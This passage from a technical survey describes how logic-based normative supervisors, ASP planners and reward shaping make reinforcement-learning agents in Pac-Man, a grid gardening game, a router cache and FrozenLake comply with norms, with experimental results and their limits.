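and the agent takes the action in C(s) with the highest Q(s, a). Suppose the Q-values are 310 for going north, where a scared ghost is within reach, 140 for going east, and less for everything else. A ban on eating ghosts removes north, so Pac-Man goes east. If the action with the highest Q-value is already compliant, the filter has no effect.

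Step 4 checks only for prohibitions, but it can also enforce an obligation to take a particular action. Pac-Man can do only one thing at a time, so the supervisor adds rules under which an obligation to do one action forbids all the others. For example, if the norms oblige Pac-Man to stop, the theory forbids the four moves, leaving stopping as the only option.

### When every action breaks a norm

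Sometimes step 4 leaves no action at all. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by testing each possible action a in turn. It adds O(a) to the theory as a fact, as if the agent were obliged to do a, and runs SPINdle again. A fact prevails over any defeasible rule that conflicts with it, so this assumption defeats the rules that forbid a, while the rules in favour of a still apply. The supervisor ignores SPINdle's conclusions this time and counts rules in its log:

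score(a) = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated.

Rules whose conditions are not met do not count. The policy receives the actions with the highest score and uses the Q-values to break any tie. Neufeld and colleagues took inspiration from an "economy principle" that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, discussed as a way to resolve conflicts between commands in the Vedas. Under this principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

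The test case is a Pac-Man version of Forrester's gentle murder. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if he does eat one, he must do it standing still. In a position from one of the recorded games, a scared ghost is directly east of him and another is just around a corner to the northwest. He can go east, go west or stop. All three actions count as eating, because a ghost might end up in his cell whatever he does. The table shows how the two norms affect the scores, leaving aside the auxiliary rules that connect moves with eating.

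| Action | Ban on eating | Duty to stand still | Score with the ban alone | Score with both norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| West | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| Stop | defeated | applied | −1 | 0 |

With the ban alone, the supervisor rated all three actions as equally bad. After Neufeld and colleagues added the secondary duty, it recommended only stopping. The rules printed in the 2022 paper don't produce this result because one is missing. From the assumption that Pac-Man ought to go east, they imply that he *ought to* eat a ghost, but the secondary duty applies only if he *does* eat one. Neufeld adds the missing rule in the 2023 dissertation.

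The score counts the norms an action breaks but ignores how likely it is to break them. Suppose going east takes Pac-Man straight towards a ghost, while going west leads him to eat one only if the second ghost comes round the corner. If the only norm is the ban on eating ghosts, these actions tie. The tie is then broken by Q-values learned in a game that awards 200 points for each ghost eaten, so the agent may well choose the move most likely to end in eating one.

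### Results in Pac-Man

For the main experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained two agents on 250 games each. The "hungry" agent learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. They trained the "safe" agent without distinguishing scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it learned to avoid them all. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without it.

| Agent | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
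|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts that the hungry agent ate in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43, with almost no effect on how often the agent won. The agent's average score fell by 398 points. Eating fewer ghosts, which are worth 200 points each, explains about 340 of those points, so compliance otherwise lowered the score only slightly. The results are close to those of Noothigattu and colleagues, whose agent learned the same ban from demonstrations.

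When the norm is a single ban, a suitable policy can do almost everything the supervisor does. Without any norms, the safe agent ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored as many points as the supervised hungry agent. The supervisor is more useful when the norms change. Neufeld and colleagues switched the hungry agent to the vegetarian norm base, which forbids eating the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent then ate no blue ghosts and 0.79 orange ones per game, won 89.3 per cent of its games and scored 1,344 points on average. A policy that avoids all ghosts would have needed new training to make this change.

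The first test, in 2021, covered only 100 games per condition, and the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts. The 43 ghosts eaten in the longer test show that a short test can easily miss rare violations.

The theories rarely contained more than 50 rules. On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 97 milliseconds to derive conclusions. Choosing a lesser evil took 46 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that calling a prover before every action could be a problem for agents that must react very quickly or process large amounts of data.

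### Unavoidable traps

Nearly all the violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The one exception in two thousand games happened when a ghost cornered him in a dead end.

Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that no other traps exist. Stopping is always possible, and it breaks the ban only if a ghost is in a neighbouring cell. In a dead end, a single ghost next to Pac-Man rules out both stopping and leaving. In a corridor or at a bend, blocking both ways out takes two ghosts. They argue that at a junction with three or four exits, two ghosts always leave at least one exit free.

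The last step assumes that a ghost can block only one exit. This is true where all corridors are one cell wide, but in an open area, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man can reach two of the cells he might enter. Suppose he can go west, north or east, with one ghost directly to his west and another to his northeast. The western ghost rules out both stopping and going west, and the other rules out going north and east. The proof therefore needs a further assumption about the shape of the maze.

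A filter that acts one step at a time cannot free Pac-Man from a trap, but it can influence which norm he breaks. In one experiment, Neufeld added a second, identical ban on eating the blue ghost, so that eating it defeated two rules, while eating the orange ghost defeated only one. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones. He ate both blue ghosts in the dead end, where he had no choice between ghosts. Duplicating the ban works because the score depends on the number of rules, so a programmer who splits one duty into two rules also doubles its weight, even if unintentionally.

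### A policy trained without the norms

Pac-Man could avoid these traps by never eating a power pellet, since the ghosts then never become scared. Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a "cautious" norm base, which forbids him from entering the two cells that contain power pellets. He ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9 per cent of his games and scored 28 points on average.

Pac-Man doesn't need the power pellets to win, but the ban on eating them created new dead ends, where he let himself be caught because the norms take precedence over survival. He could also be caught because of the Q-values, which estimate future reward on the assumption that he will be free to take the best action later. In training, stopping next to a power pellet barely reduced his expected reward, because he could eat the pellet one step later. The supervisor now filters out the move to the pellet, and stopping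 may have the next highest Q-value. If he stops, he faces the same choice again and can stay there until a ghost arrives.

A small maze of 5 by 3 cells causes similar problems even with the ordinary vegan norm. The supervised agent ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent and its average score from 442 to 25. The maze has few safe cells, so an agent barred from its best move is more likely to lose there than in a larger maze.

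In an "over-cautious" version, the norms put whole regions of the large maze off limits, including some of the ordinary food, so Pac-Man could not win without breaking a norm. He lost all 1,000 games. A designer may want this strictness from a machine that works near people, but the supervisor does not warn the designer when a norm base makes the task impossible.

### Permission after a first violation

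Neufeld and colleagues also tried norms that change during the game. Under the "all-or-nothing" norm base, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, he may eat as many as he likes. A defeasible theory describes a single moment, so the supervisor has to carry a fact such as `violated` from one step to the next. A defeater conditioned on this fact then lifts the ban.

In 1,000 games, Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them legally. A second version, which permits him to eat another ghost only if it is the same colour as the first, led to 57 violations and 68 ghosts eaten. Counting the ghosts eaten would therefore overstate the violations, so an evaluator has to know which norms were in force at each moment.

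Neufeld and colleagues noticed that there were more first violations (55 in 1,000 games) than ghosts eaten under the plain vegan norm (43). They suggest that the agent, by earning points for the extra ghosts, learned to get into positions where it couldn't avoid eating one. This would be a serious flaw in a system that keeps learning, because the permission would reward the first offence. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment illustrates the danger but is weak evidence for it.

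### The same filter in ASP

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the DDL reasoner with the ASP solver DLV and kept the rest of the framework, including the 250 training games and 1,000 test games. Their program expresses the norms as weak constraints and uses a hard constraint to ensure that at least one action remains allowed. The solver's ordinary search for the answer set with the lowest total penalty also finds the lesser evil, so no separate procedure is needed.

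| Norms and reasoner | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, DDL | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, ASP | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, DDL | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, ASP | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 | 0.788 | 6.5 s |

The two reasoners behave almost identically. With the vegan norms, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts under ASP and 43 under DDL, a difference that chance could again explain. With the vegetarian norms, the ASP agent won about as often as the DDL agent did in the longer DDL test, which the table uses and in which Pac-Man won 89.3 per cent of games. Hatschka and colleagues instead compared their result with the first DDL test of 100 games, in which Pac-Man won 94 per cent, and suggested that their agent won less often because it would rather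 lose a game than eat a ghost.

The ASP version was about a third faster, but we can infer little about the two logics from this. If the times are for whole games, a few hundred proofs at roughly a millisecond each would take well under a second. Most of the ten seconds must then be spent on other work, such as translating states and running the game.

ASP makes priorities easier to express. Hatschka and colleagues tested a "weak vegan" norm base with three duties:

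- Never eat the blue ghost.
- Do not eat the orange ghost unless you have already eaten a ghost.
- After eating a ghost, stop for one move.

The first duty has priority level 3 and the others have level 2. Pac-Man ate 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. The results were similar when Neufeld duplicated a DDL rule, but in this version a reader can see the priority in the program.

The ASP program is harder to read in another respect, because the abstract action "eat" no longer appears in it. It forbids eating by forbidding moves towards scared ghosts in each relevant position, whereas the DDL version keeps the general ban as a separate rule. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that even a simple duty can take many weak constraints to encode.

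### Shields computed in advance

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues had already introduced a similar filter, called shielding, which blocks unsafe actions and lets the learned policy choose among the rest. The engineer states a safety requirement in linear temporal logic, and a program computes the shield from this requirement and a model of the environment before the agent starts work.

A shield can look ahead because it uses a model of how the environment will develop, while the normative supervisor acts only when the agent's next move would break a norm. The supervisor doesn't need such a model, and an operator can change its norms while the agent is running, whereas adding a requirement to a shield means computing a new one.

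Neufeld and colleagues also argue that linear temporal logic is poorly suited to contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld's dissertation illustrates this with a simulated merchant who carries wood and ore through a forest to a market. The merchant must avoid areas with bandits, but if attacked in one, must negotiate by handing over the goods. The merchant can walk around one dangerous area but has to cross another to reach the market.

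A merchant required to "never be in danger" cannot leave home. If the engineer drops this requirement and keeps only the duty to negotiate, the best route leads through both dangerous areas. With the supervisor, the merchant behaved as intended, handing over the goods in the first area and avoiding the second. The comparison shows a weakness of this particular translation into temporal logic. Neufeld leaves open whether a more elaborate translation, with separate requirements for ideal and less than ideal behaviour, could succeed.

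### What the violation log explains

Whenever no possible action complies with the norms, the supervisor saves a report with the time, the state of the game, the possible actions and the recommendation. An investigator can feed the saved state back into the supervisor and inspect the rules and conclusions behind the recommendation.

The norm base determines how much this explains. In one version, Neufeld replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to be benevolent. Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. Pac-Man behaves as before, but an investigator can now trace the ban on a move north back to the duty of benevolence.

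Neufeld and colleagues also used the reports to improve the norms. After the reports revealed the dead end, the researchers added a rule that keeps Pac-Man away from dangerous places while a ghost is near. With this rule, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in a test of 100 vegetarian games.

But a report covers only the moment of the violation. It can show that every move would have broken the ban, but not why Pac-Man entered the corridor. The agent made that decision several steps earlier, based on Q-values that no rule explains.

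The log can also miss an event. In the first vegetarian test, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, but the supervisor produced no report, so the log showed no violation. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. When Pac-Man makes such a move, the game first makes the ghosts scared and then determines who eats whom. The supervisor checked the move before the ghost became scared, so the theory did not forbid it.

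### What "provably compliant" means

Neufeld and colleagues prove that the filter returns either no actions or only compliant ones, where an action is compliant if the theory contains no proof that it is forbidden. The theorem therefore guarantees compliance only relative to the encoding, so the accident with the power pellet does not contradict it. If the facts are wrong or a rule is missing, the filter can approve an action that breaks the intended norm.

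The theorem also covers only a single step, so the filter can allow every move that leads to an unavoidable violation. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car follows a one-way street to a private road, where driving on and reversing are both violations. Looking further ahead requires a planner, which the next section discusses.

Even within one step, the original test is too narrow. Suppose an attacked merchant could negotiate by either handing over the goods or offering a promise. The theory proves a duty to negotiate but does not forbid any particular action, so the filter would also let the merchant fight. Adding rules that turn the duty to negotiate into a duty to take each of the two actions would not solve the problem. The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each duty would forbid the other action.

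Neufeld's dissertation therefore introduces a second reasoner. For each possible action, the reasoner adds the action to the theory as a fact, derives the consequences, and counts the violations. A violation is a statement p for which the theory proves O(p) but refutes p. An action with no violations is compliant. If no action is compliant, the supervisor returns those with the fewest violations. In the merchant's case, both ways of negotiating are compliant, but fighting is not.

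Neufeld can prove that the lesser evil chosen by the second reasoner involves the fewest violations, which was not possible in general for the first. However, the second reasoner runs the prover once for every possible action at every step, while the first needs only a single run in most states. Neufeld used the second reasoner in the merchant experiments but kept the faster first one for the thousands of games of Pac-Man. The second reasoner compares actions by the number of norms they break, so two trivial violations count as worse than one grave one unless the programmer adds further rules.

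These experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and researchers have since changed almost every part of the design. Neufeld (2022) moved the supervisor into training so that the agent's Q-values could reflect the norms. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds the count of violations to that training and shows how to build a "normative filter" that removes the need to call the prover at every step. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a method that penalizes the agent for violations during training and needs no theorem prover.

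## How can an agent plan ahead to avoid violations?

A filter that checks one move at a time lets Pac-Man walk into a corridor between two scared ghosts, because no single step on the way breaks a norm. To keep him out, a program has to look several moves ahead. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) use an ASP planner to search for a short sequence of actions that avoids violations and otherwise stays close to what the agent has learned.

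Adam and Eiter designed their planner for norms that appear after training. For example, a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule may still overtake cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining it to overtake more gently takes time, so the planner keeps the car in service until a new policy is ready. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) address how to teach the agent the new norms.

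### Plans that work whatever happens

The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of planning. In classical planning, the agent knows the starting state and every action has one predictable result, as in Tummala and Inclezan's traffic example. In conformant planning, the starting state or the results of actions are uncertain, and the plan must succeed in every possible case. In conditional planning, the agent can gather information while carrying out the plan, so the plan may contain branches such as "if the gate is locked, go around".

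A well-known toy problem for conformant planning involves a bomb and a toilet. The agent can dunk the bomb in the bowl or flush. *Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming* presents a version in which the only plan that works in every case is to dunk the bomb and then flush.

A program can check a classical plan by simulating it once, but to check a conformant plan it has to consider everything the environment might do. A frog that can hop in four directions has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of hops over six steps, and two frogs together have almost 17 million. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) points out that even verifying a given plan remains hard when the plan is short.

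If plans can have any length, conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, which means roughly that the memory a program needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With a polynomial limit on plan length, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as ASP with disjunctions. ASP can therefore express it, but an agent that has to act within a fraction of a second has time to compute only short plans.

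### What a policy fix is

Adam and Eiter illustrate their definitions with a game called Gardener, in which an agent has to walk across a grid to a target cell as quickly as possible. The agent kills any plant or frog it steps on. Plants stay where they are, while frogs move in an arbitrary direction at every step. The agent learned its route without taking living things into account, and someone then adds the norm "do not kill".

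Let Φ be this norm and p(Φ, s, t) the penalty for violating it in state s at time t. Depending on what the frogs do, a policy π′ can lead to many courses of events from the present time t onwards. Its worst-case penalty is

W(π′) = max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s_t′, t′), summed over all t′ > t,

where σ ranges over the courses of events that are possible under π′. A policy fix is a policy with the lowest W. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that ranks best by the agent's Q-values. A fix is strict if W is 0, so that no violation can happen whatever the frogs do.

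A strict fix can keep every frog alive and still never bring the gardener to the target. Adam and Eiter therefore define a utility-based fix as well, which maximises

r(π′) − W(π′),

where r(π′) is the expected return. Suppose the route around a flower bed has an expected return of 40 and kills nothing, while the route through it has an expected return of 100 and kills one plant. An ordinary policy fix takes the route around, however small the penalty for killing. A utility-based fix does so only if the penalty is above 60. With a penalty of 50, trampling the plant is worth 50 and sparing it only 40.

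To limit the computation, Adam and Eiter cut the plan off after k steps and call the result a k-policy fix. The agent carries out one or more steps of the plan, observes what happened, and plans again. Adam and Eiter note that with k = 1, this amounts to the normative supervisor.

A policy can react to events, but the solver returns a fixed sequence of actions, so it is more cautious than the definition requires. Suppose a robot has to pass through one of two gates, and a pedestrian is about to step in front of one of them. No fixed sequence is safe, because the pedestrian might choose the same gate, but the robot can avoid this by waiting a moment and then taking the free gate. Planning again at every step recovers some of this flexibility, but the solver still evaluates each plan as if the robot could not react while carrying it out.

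### Guessing a sequence of actions

The ASP program has two parts. One guesses what the agent will do over the next k steps, and the other checks the guess against the environment. For Gardener, the guessing part looks roughly like this:

```
agent(0,2,6).   plant(4,4).
north(T) | south(T) | west(T) | east(T) :- T = 1..k.
agent(T,C-1,R) :- agent(T-1,C,R), west(T).
:~ agent(T,C,R), plant(C,R).          [1@2]
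#maximize { V@1,T : reward(V,A,T) }.
```

The agent starts in column 2, row 6, and there is a plant in column 4, row 4. The disjunction makes the solver choose a direction for each time step. The next rule reduces the column number by one when the agent steps west, and similar rules cover the other directions. The weak constraint adds a penalty of 1 at priority level 2 whenever the agent stands on a plant.

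The last line adds the Q-values at the lower priority level 1. The solver first finds the plans that kill the fewest plants and only then compares them by how well they follow the learned policy. Adam and Eiter convert the Q-values into a ranking of actions, so Q-values of 310, 300 and 20 become first, second and third choice. The ranking doesn't show that the second choice is almost as good as the first and the third is much worse.

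If only the agent moves, this part of the program is enough. Each sequence of actions has one outcome, and the solver picks the sequence with the best outcome.

### Checking it against every move of the frog

A moving frog needs different treatment, because the norm requires a plan under which the frog cannot die, whatever moves it makes. Letting the solver guess the frog's moves too, and adding a constraint that rejects any answer set in which the agent steps on it, would not guarantee this. The solver would accept a plan as long as at least one sequence of frog moves let the frog survive.

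The standard remedy is a technique called saturation. In a small example program, the agent can go north or east. The frog may or may not hop into the northern cell, so going north is dangerous and going east is safe.

```
north | east.
frogIn | frogOut.
sat :- east.
sat :- north, frogOut.
frogIn  :- sat.
frogOut :- sat.
:- not sat.
```

The atom `sat` means that the frog survives. Whenever `sat` holds, the fifth and sixth lines add both of the frog's moves to the answer set, although the frog can make only one of them. The answer set is then "saturated", so it no longer describes a particular course of events. The constraint in the last line rules out every answer set without `sat`.

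Saturation works because an answer set must be minimal.

1. For the plan to go north, the only candidate with `sat` is {north, frogIn, frogOut, sat}.
2. Since this candidate contains `sat`, the test for answer sets deletes the constraint `:- not sat`.
3. The smaller set {north, frogIn} obeys all the remaining rules. It describes the case in which the frog hops in and dies.
4. The candidate is therefore not minimal, and the solver rejects the plan.
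5. For the plan to go east, the candidate is {east, frogIn, frogOut, sat}. Any smaller set that contains `east` must also contain `sat`, and hence both frog moves, so no smaller set obeys the rules.
6. The solver accepts the plan to go east.

A fatal course of events is a counterexample that rules out the plan, so a plan remains only if it works for every move the frog could make.

In the full program, a chain of atoms `ok(0)`, `ok(1)` and so on records that the frog has survived up to each step, and `ok(k)` triggers `sat`. The frog's guessed moves may include impossible ones, such as a hop into a wall. An ordinary constraint against these moves would interfere with saturation, so a rule derives `sat` instead, which prevents them from counting as counterexamples.

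Penalties need a different mechanism because a saturated answer set contains all of the frog's positions at once, so a weak constraint would count collisions that never happen. Adam and Eiter let the solver mark individual time steps as "bad". A bad step counts as acceptable, but the solver minimises the number of bad steps. The rule they print, `ok(T) :- bad(T)`, does not require the earlier steps to be acceptable, so the solver could accept a whole series of killings by marking only the last step as bad. Adding the condition `ok(T-1)` prevents this.

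Even then, the program counts the steps at which a killing is possible, which can exceed the worst-case number of killings. If the agent might kill a frog at step 2 or at step 3, but never at both, the program counts two violations, although there is only one under the definition of a policy fix.

Most people find such programs hard to write and read. Even "do not kill" takes a dozen rules. *Beyond NP* (2019) notes that modellers consider saturation difficult, and proposes extending ASP with explicit quantifiers, so that a programmer can directly state that a plan exists under which every course of events is acceptable. Adam and Eiter name this extension as a possible replacement for saturation. *Stable-Unstable Semantics* (2016) offers another, in which one program generates plans and a second searches for ways they fail.

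### Making the planner fast enough

Before an ASP solver can search, it has to replace each variable in the program with every possible value. This step, called grounding, often takes longer than the search. Adam and Eiter reduce the work in three ways.

The solver clingo can keep a grounded program in memory and switch individual facts on and off, which its developers call multi-shot solving. The planner grounds the rules once for every position the agent and the frogs could occupy, then at each step switches on only the facts that describe the current situation. This makes the delay at the start longer.

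Splitting each position atom into a column atom and a row atom makes the grounded program smaller. To test whether the agent and a frog are in different cells, a rule that uses full positions needs an instance for every pair of cells. On a 100 by 100 grid, that is 10,000² = 100 million instances per time step. With separate atoms, one rule can compare columns and another can compare rows, and each needs only 100² = 10,000 instances per time step.

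Finally, the planner uses only a window around the agent, with a radius of r cells. An agent and a frog moving toward each other close the distance by two cells per step, so nothing outside the window can affect the agent for about r/2 steps. Once the program has started, the time per step hardly depends on the size of the grid. But a window of radius 5 is too small for a six-step plan, because a frog that starts outside it may reach the agent before the plan ends.

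### Results in Gardener

Adam and Eiter tested the planner on randomly generated grids that were one-quarter walls. They used utility-based fixes in all their experiments and set the penalty for killing higher than the reward for any action. They also had to add several adjustments by hand. For example, they penalised plans that return to an earlier state, because an agent that avoids every killing may otherwise walk in circles.

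The table shows the results on the largest grids, which had 100 by 100 cells. The grids without frogs contained 1,000 plants, and the others contained 250 plants and 250 frogs. The agent made a new plan at every step.

| Window and horizon | Plants killed, no frogs present | Time per step | Plants and frogs killed, frogs present | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 11.2 | – | 4.00 + 2.80 | 0.05 s |
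| r = 3, k = 1 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 2.02 + 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 0.96 + 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.86 + 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| r = 5, k = 4 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.90 + 0.76 | 1.42 s |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.02 + 0.66 | 6.53 s |

In Gardener, a one-step filter roughly halved the number of killings, and a planner that looked further ahead halved it again. An agent that sees a plant only when it is about to step on it may already be in a passage with no other way through.

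With frogs, the largest settings took 6.5 seconds per step, plus almost 55 seconds to start, and the agent killed slightly more than with the smaller window. Carrying out two steps of each plan before making a new one halved the average time per step and had little effect on the killings. With r = 3 and k = 6, for instance, the total killed was 1.46 instead of 1.50.

### Results in Pac-Man

For Pac-Man, Adam and Eiter trained their own hungry agent, then added the vegan norm. They ran 1,000 games per setting in the standard maze and in a larger one of 28 by 27 cells with four ghosts. The planner's window had a radius of 5 in all rows below.

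| | Standard maze: ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score | Large maze: ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| k = 1 | 0.02 | 91% | 1,209 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| k = 2 | 0.04 | 93% | 1,236 | 0.08 | 83% | 2,126 |
| k = 4 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,262 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| k = 6 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

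The first step of lookahead produced most of the gain in compliance, which repeats what the normative supervisor had already achieved in the standard maze. In the large maze, a longer horizon prevented about two thirds of the remaining violations, though these were already rare.

With k = 1, the agent won slightly fewer games in the large maze with the norm than without it. With k = 6, it won 88 per cent of its games, seven points more than without any norm, which is too large a difference to put down to chance in 1,000 games. This is probably because hunting ghosts is dangerous, since a scared ghost may recover just as Pac-Man reaches it. A planner that keeps well clear of ghosts avoids both eating them by accident and being caught by them. The average score still fell by 369 points. The uneaten ghosts would have been worth about 450, so the agent made up part of the loss elsewhere.

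Another version of the "vegetarian" norm reverses the earlier one and permits eating only the blue ghost. Under this norm, the agent ate practically no forbidden ghosts in the standard maze at any horizon. Average planning time never exceeded 54 milliseconds. The planner made little difference for an agent that could not see whether ghosts were scared and so avoided them anyway.

### A router's cache

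Adam and Eiter also tried the method outside grid games. In a content-centric network, a router stores popular items so it can deliver them without fetching them from the original provider. They simulated a router with room for 18 items and imposed two norms. The router was not allowed to keep news, which had low priority, for more than 10 time steps, or to delete government content less than 20 time steps old.

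The router's existing policy deleted whatever had gone longest without a request. Over five simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each, a planner with k = 3 reduced violations of the news norm from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government norm from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where requests for government content filled the cache and some violations were unavoidable.

The deletion rule in this test was a standard one that a programmer wrote by hand, not one the agent learned. The result suggests that the planner can correct any policy that ranks its options. The test is weak evidence about how much the planner reduces performance, because the router found a requested item in its cache only 25 times across all five scenarios without the planner and 24 times with it.

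### Planning with a wrong model on FrozenLake

All of these planners had an accurate list of what the environment might do. A diploma thesis from the same Viennese project, *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025), gives an idea of what happens when a planner lacks such a list. It uses FrozenLake, a small standard test world in which an agent must cross an icy grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Because the ice is slippery, the agent in Schmitt's version moves as intended 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other.

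Schmitt added a second figure, the "traverser", that crosses the ice on a fixed path, and cracked tiles that break if both figures stand on them. There are also presents to pick up. The norms include two pairs of a primary duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation:

- Do not stand on the traverser's tile. If you do, keep moving in the same direction.
- Do not leave the safe tiles, which have no hole next to them. If you are on an unsafe tile, return to a safe one.

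Other norms require the agent to reach the goal, to move towards it, and either to collect the presents or to leave them alone. Each norm is written as a rule for telingo, an extension of clingo that can refer to earlier and later states. Each norm has a priority level, with the secondary duty one level above the primary one. Schmitt deliberately built the model as if the agent never slips and the traverser never moves, although both can happen.

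During training, the agent consulted the planner whenever it reached a new state. This helped a lot on simple levels. On one level of 6 by 4 tiles, the agent reached the goal in 1 per cent of test runs after training without the planner and in 47 per cent after training with it. But on a level where the agent and the traverser approach each other along the same row, the planner led the agent straight to a cracked tile, where they met and fell in. The success rate on that level fell from 25 to 15 per cent.

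The norms about safe tiles worked well. On a 4-by-4 level, they reduced the average number of failures to return to safety from 1.38 to 0.32 per run. They also raised the success rate from 61 to 85 per cent, because an agent that keeps away from holes is less likely to slide into one. However, the safer route brought the agent onto the traverser's tile more often, 0.89 times per run instead of 0.18. Norms about the traverser were harder to learn because the planner could not predict where the traverser would go next.

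Schmitt also tested the planner on some classic puzzles. When taking a present conflicted with leaving it, the planner chose one of the two. It handled versions of Ross's paradox and Sartre's dilemma without trouble. Expressing a norm as an obligation or as a prohibition of the opposite made no significant difference.

Finally, Schmitt compared the planner with three ways to enforce the norms on an agent that had already been trained. The one-step filter allowed only the actions with the fewest immediate violations. Policy fixing checked the agent's intended path and replaced its next action if the path broke a norm. Reward shaping changed the rewards to penalise violations.

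| Enforcement | Goal reached, 7 × 4 level | Goal reached, 8 × 8 level | Times on the traverser's tile per run, 8 × 8 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 52% | about 54% | about 0.42 |
| One-step filter | 11% | 54% | 0.42 |
| Policy fixing | 9% | 24% | 0.54 |
| Reward shaping | 55% | 74% | 0.22 |

Policy fixing made the agent worse at its task and, on the larger level, worse at avoiding the traverser. Schmitt gives two reasons. The corrections came from the same planner, with the same false assumptions. And with many norms in force, the planner found a violation at almost every step, so it overrode nearly everything the agent had learned. Reward shaping did better because its feedback came from what happened on the ice, including the traverser's real movements.

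These results are compatible with those of Adam and Eiter, whose program checks every move that a frog or ghost could make. They show how much such a check depends on having a complete list of possible moves.

### What the planner has to be told

Someone has to write the model by hand for each new domain. Game designers know every move a ghost can make, but nobody has a complete list of what a cyclist might do. If the model includes every physically possible swerve, no plan for overtaking is safe in all cases, but if it leaves out the unlikely ones, the guarantee doesn't cover them. The planner considers only the worst case and doesn't weigh outcomes by their probability, so it treats an unlikely violation the same as a likely one.

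The published program also treats the results of the agent's own actions as predictable and only the other figures' moves as uncertain. This is accurate for Pac-Man, but not for a robot on ice, which may slip.

Adam and Eiter restrict themselves to maintenance obligations. An achievement obligation, such as returning a library book by Friday, is hard to handle with a short planning horizon. If the agent plans six steps ahead, no plan it considers on Monday violates the obligation. By the time the deadline is within six steps, the library may be more than six steps away, too far for the agent to return the book on time.

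Schmitt's agent had a similar problem with its duty to reach the goal, which the planner counted as violated only at the end of a plan. When the traverser blocks one of two routes to the goal, the agent turns back to take the other. If the traverser then moves to that route, the agent turns round again. On one of the levels, a norm against meeting the traverser reduced the success rate from 32 to 13 per cent in this way, and the agent still met the traverser just as often.

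## How can the reasoner's verdicts train the agent?

An agent can learn to avoid violations if it loses points for them during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* introduced this method as norm-guided RL. A planner, by contrast, has to search for a safe route at every step and needs a model of everything that might happen.

### A second set of Q-values

At every step of training, the program builds the theory Th(s) for the current state, as the normative supervisor does, and runs the theorem prover on it. It does not block the agent's chosen action. It only checks whether the theory forbids that action, and adds a second reward to the one for the task:

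R_N(s, a) = −1 if Th(s) proves O(¬a), and 0 otherwise.

The agent keeps two sets of Q-values. Q predicts points from the task, and Q_N predicts penalties. Both follow the usual Q-learning rule, so for the norms the agent computes

Q_N(s, a) ← Q_N(s, a) + α[R_N(s, a) + γ max Q_N(s′, a′) − Q_N(s, a)].

This rule passes a penalty back to the decisions that led to it. Suppose Pac-Man enters a corridor where he will have to eat a ghost three steps later. With γ = 0.9, Q_N for entering converges to 0.9³ × (−1) = −0.729, while Q_N for a safe route is 0. No norm forbids entering the corridor, so a one-step filter would allow it, but the trained agent has a reason to take the safe route. The agent also needs no model of how ghosts move, because it learns from earlier games.

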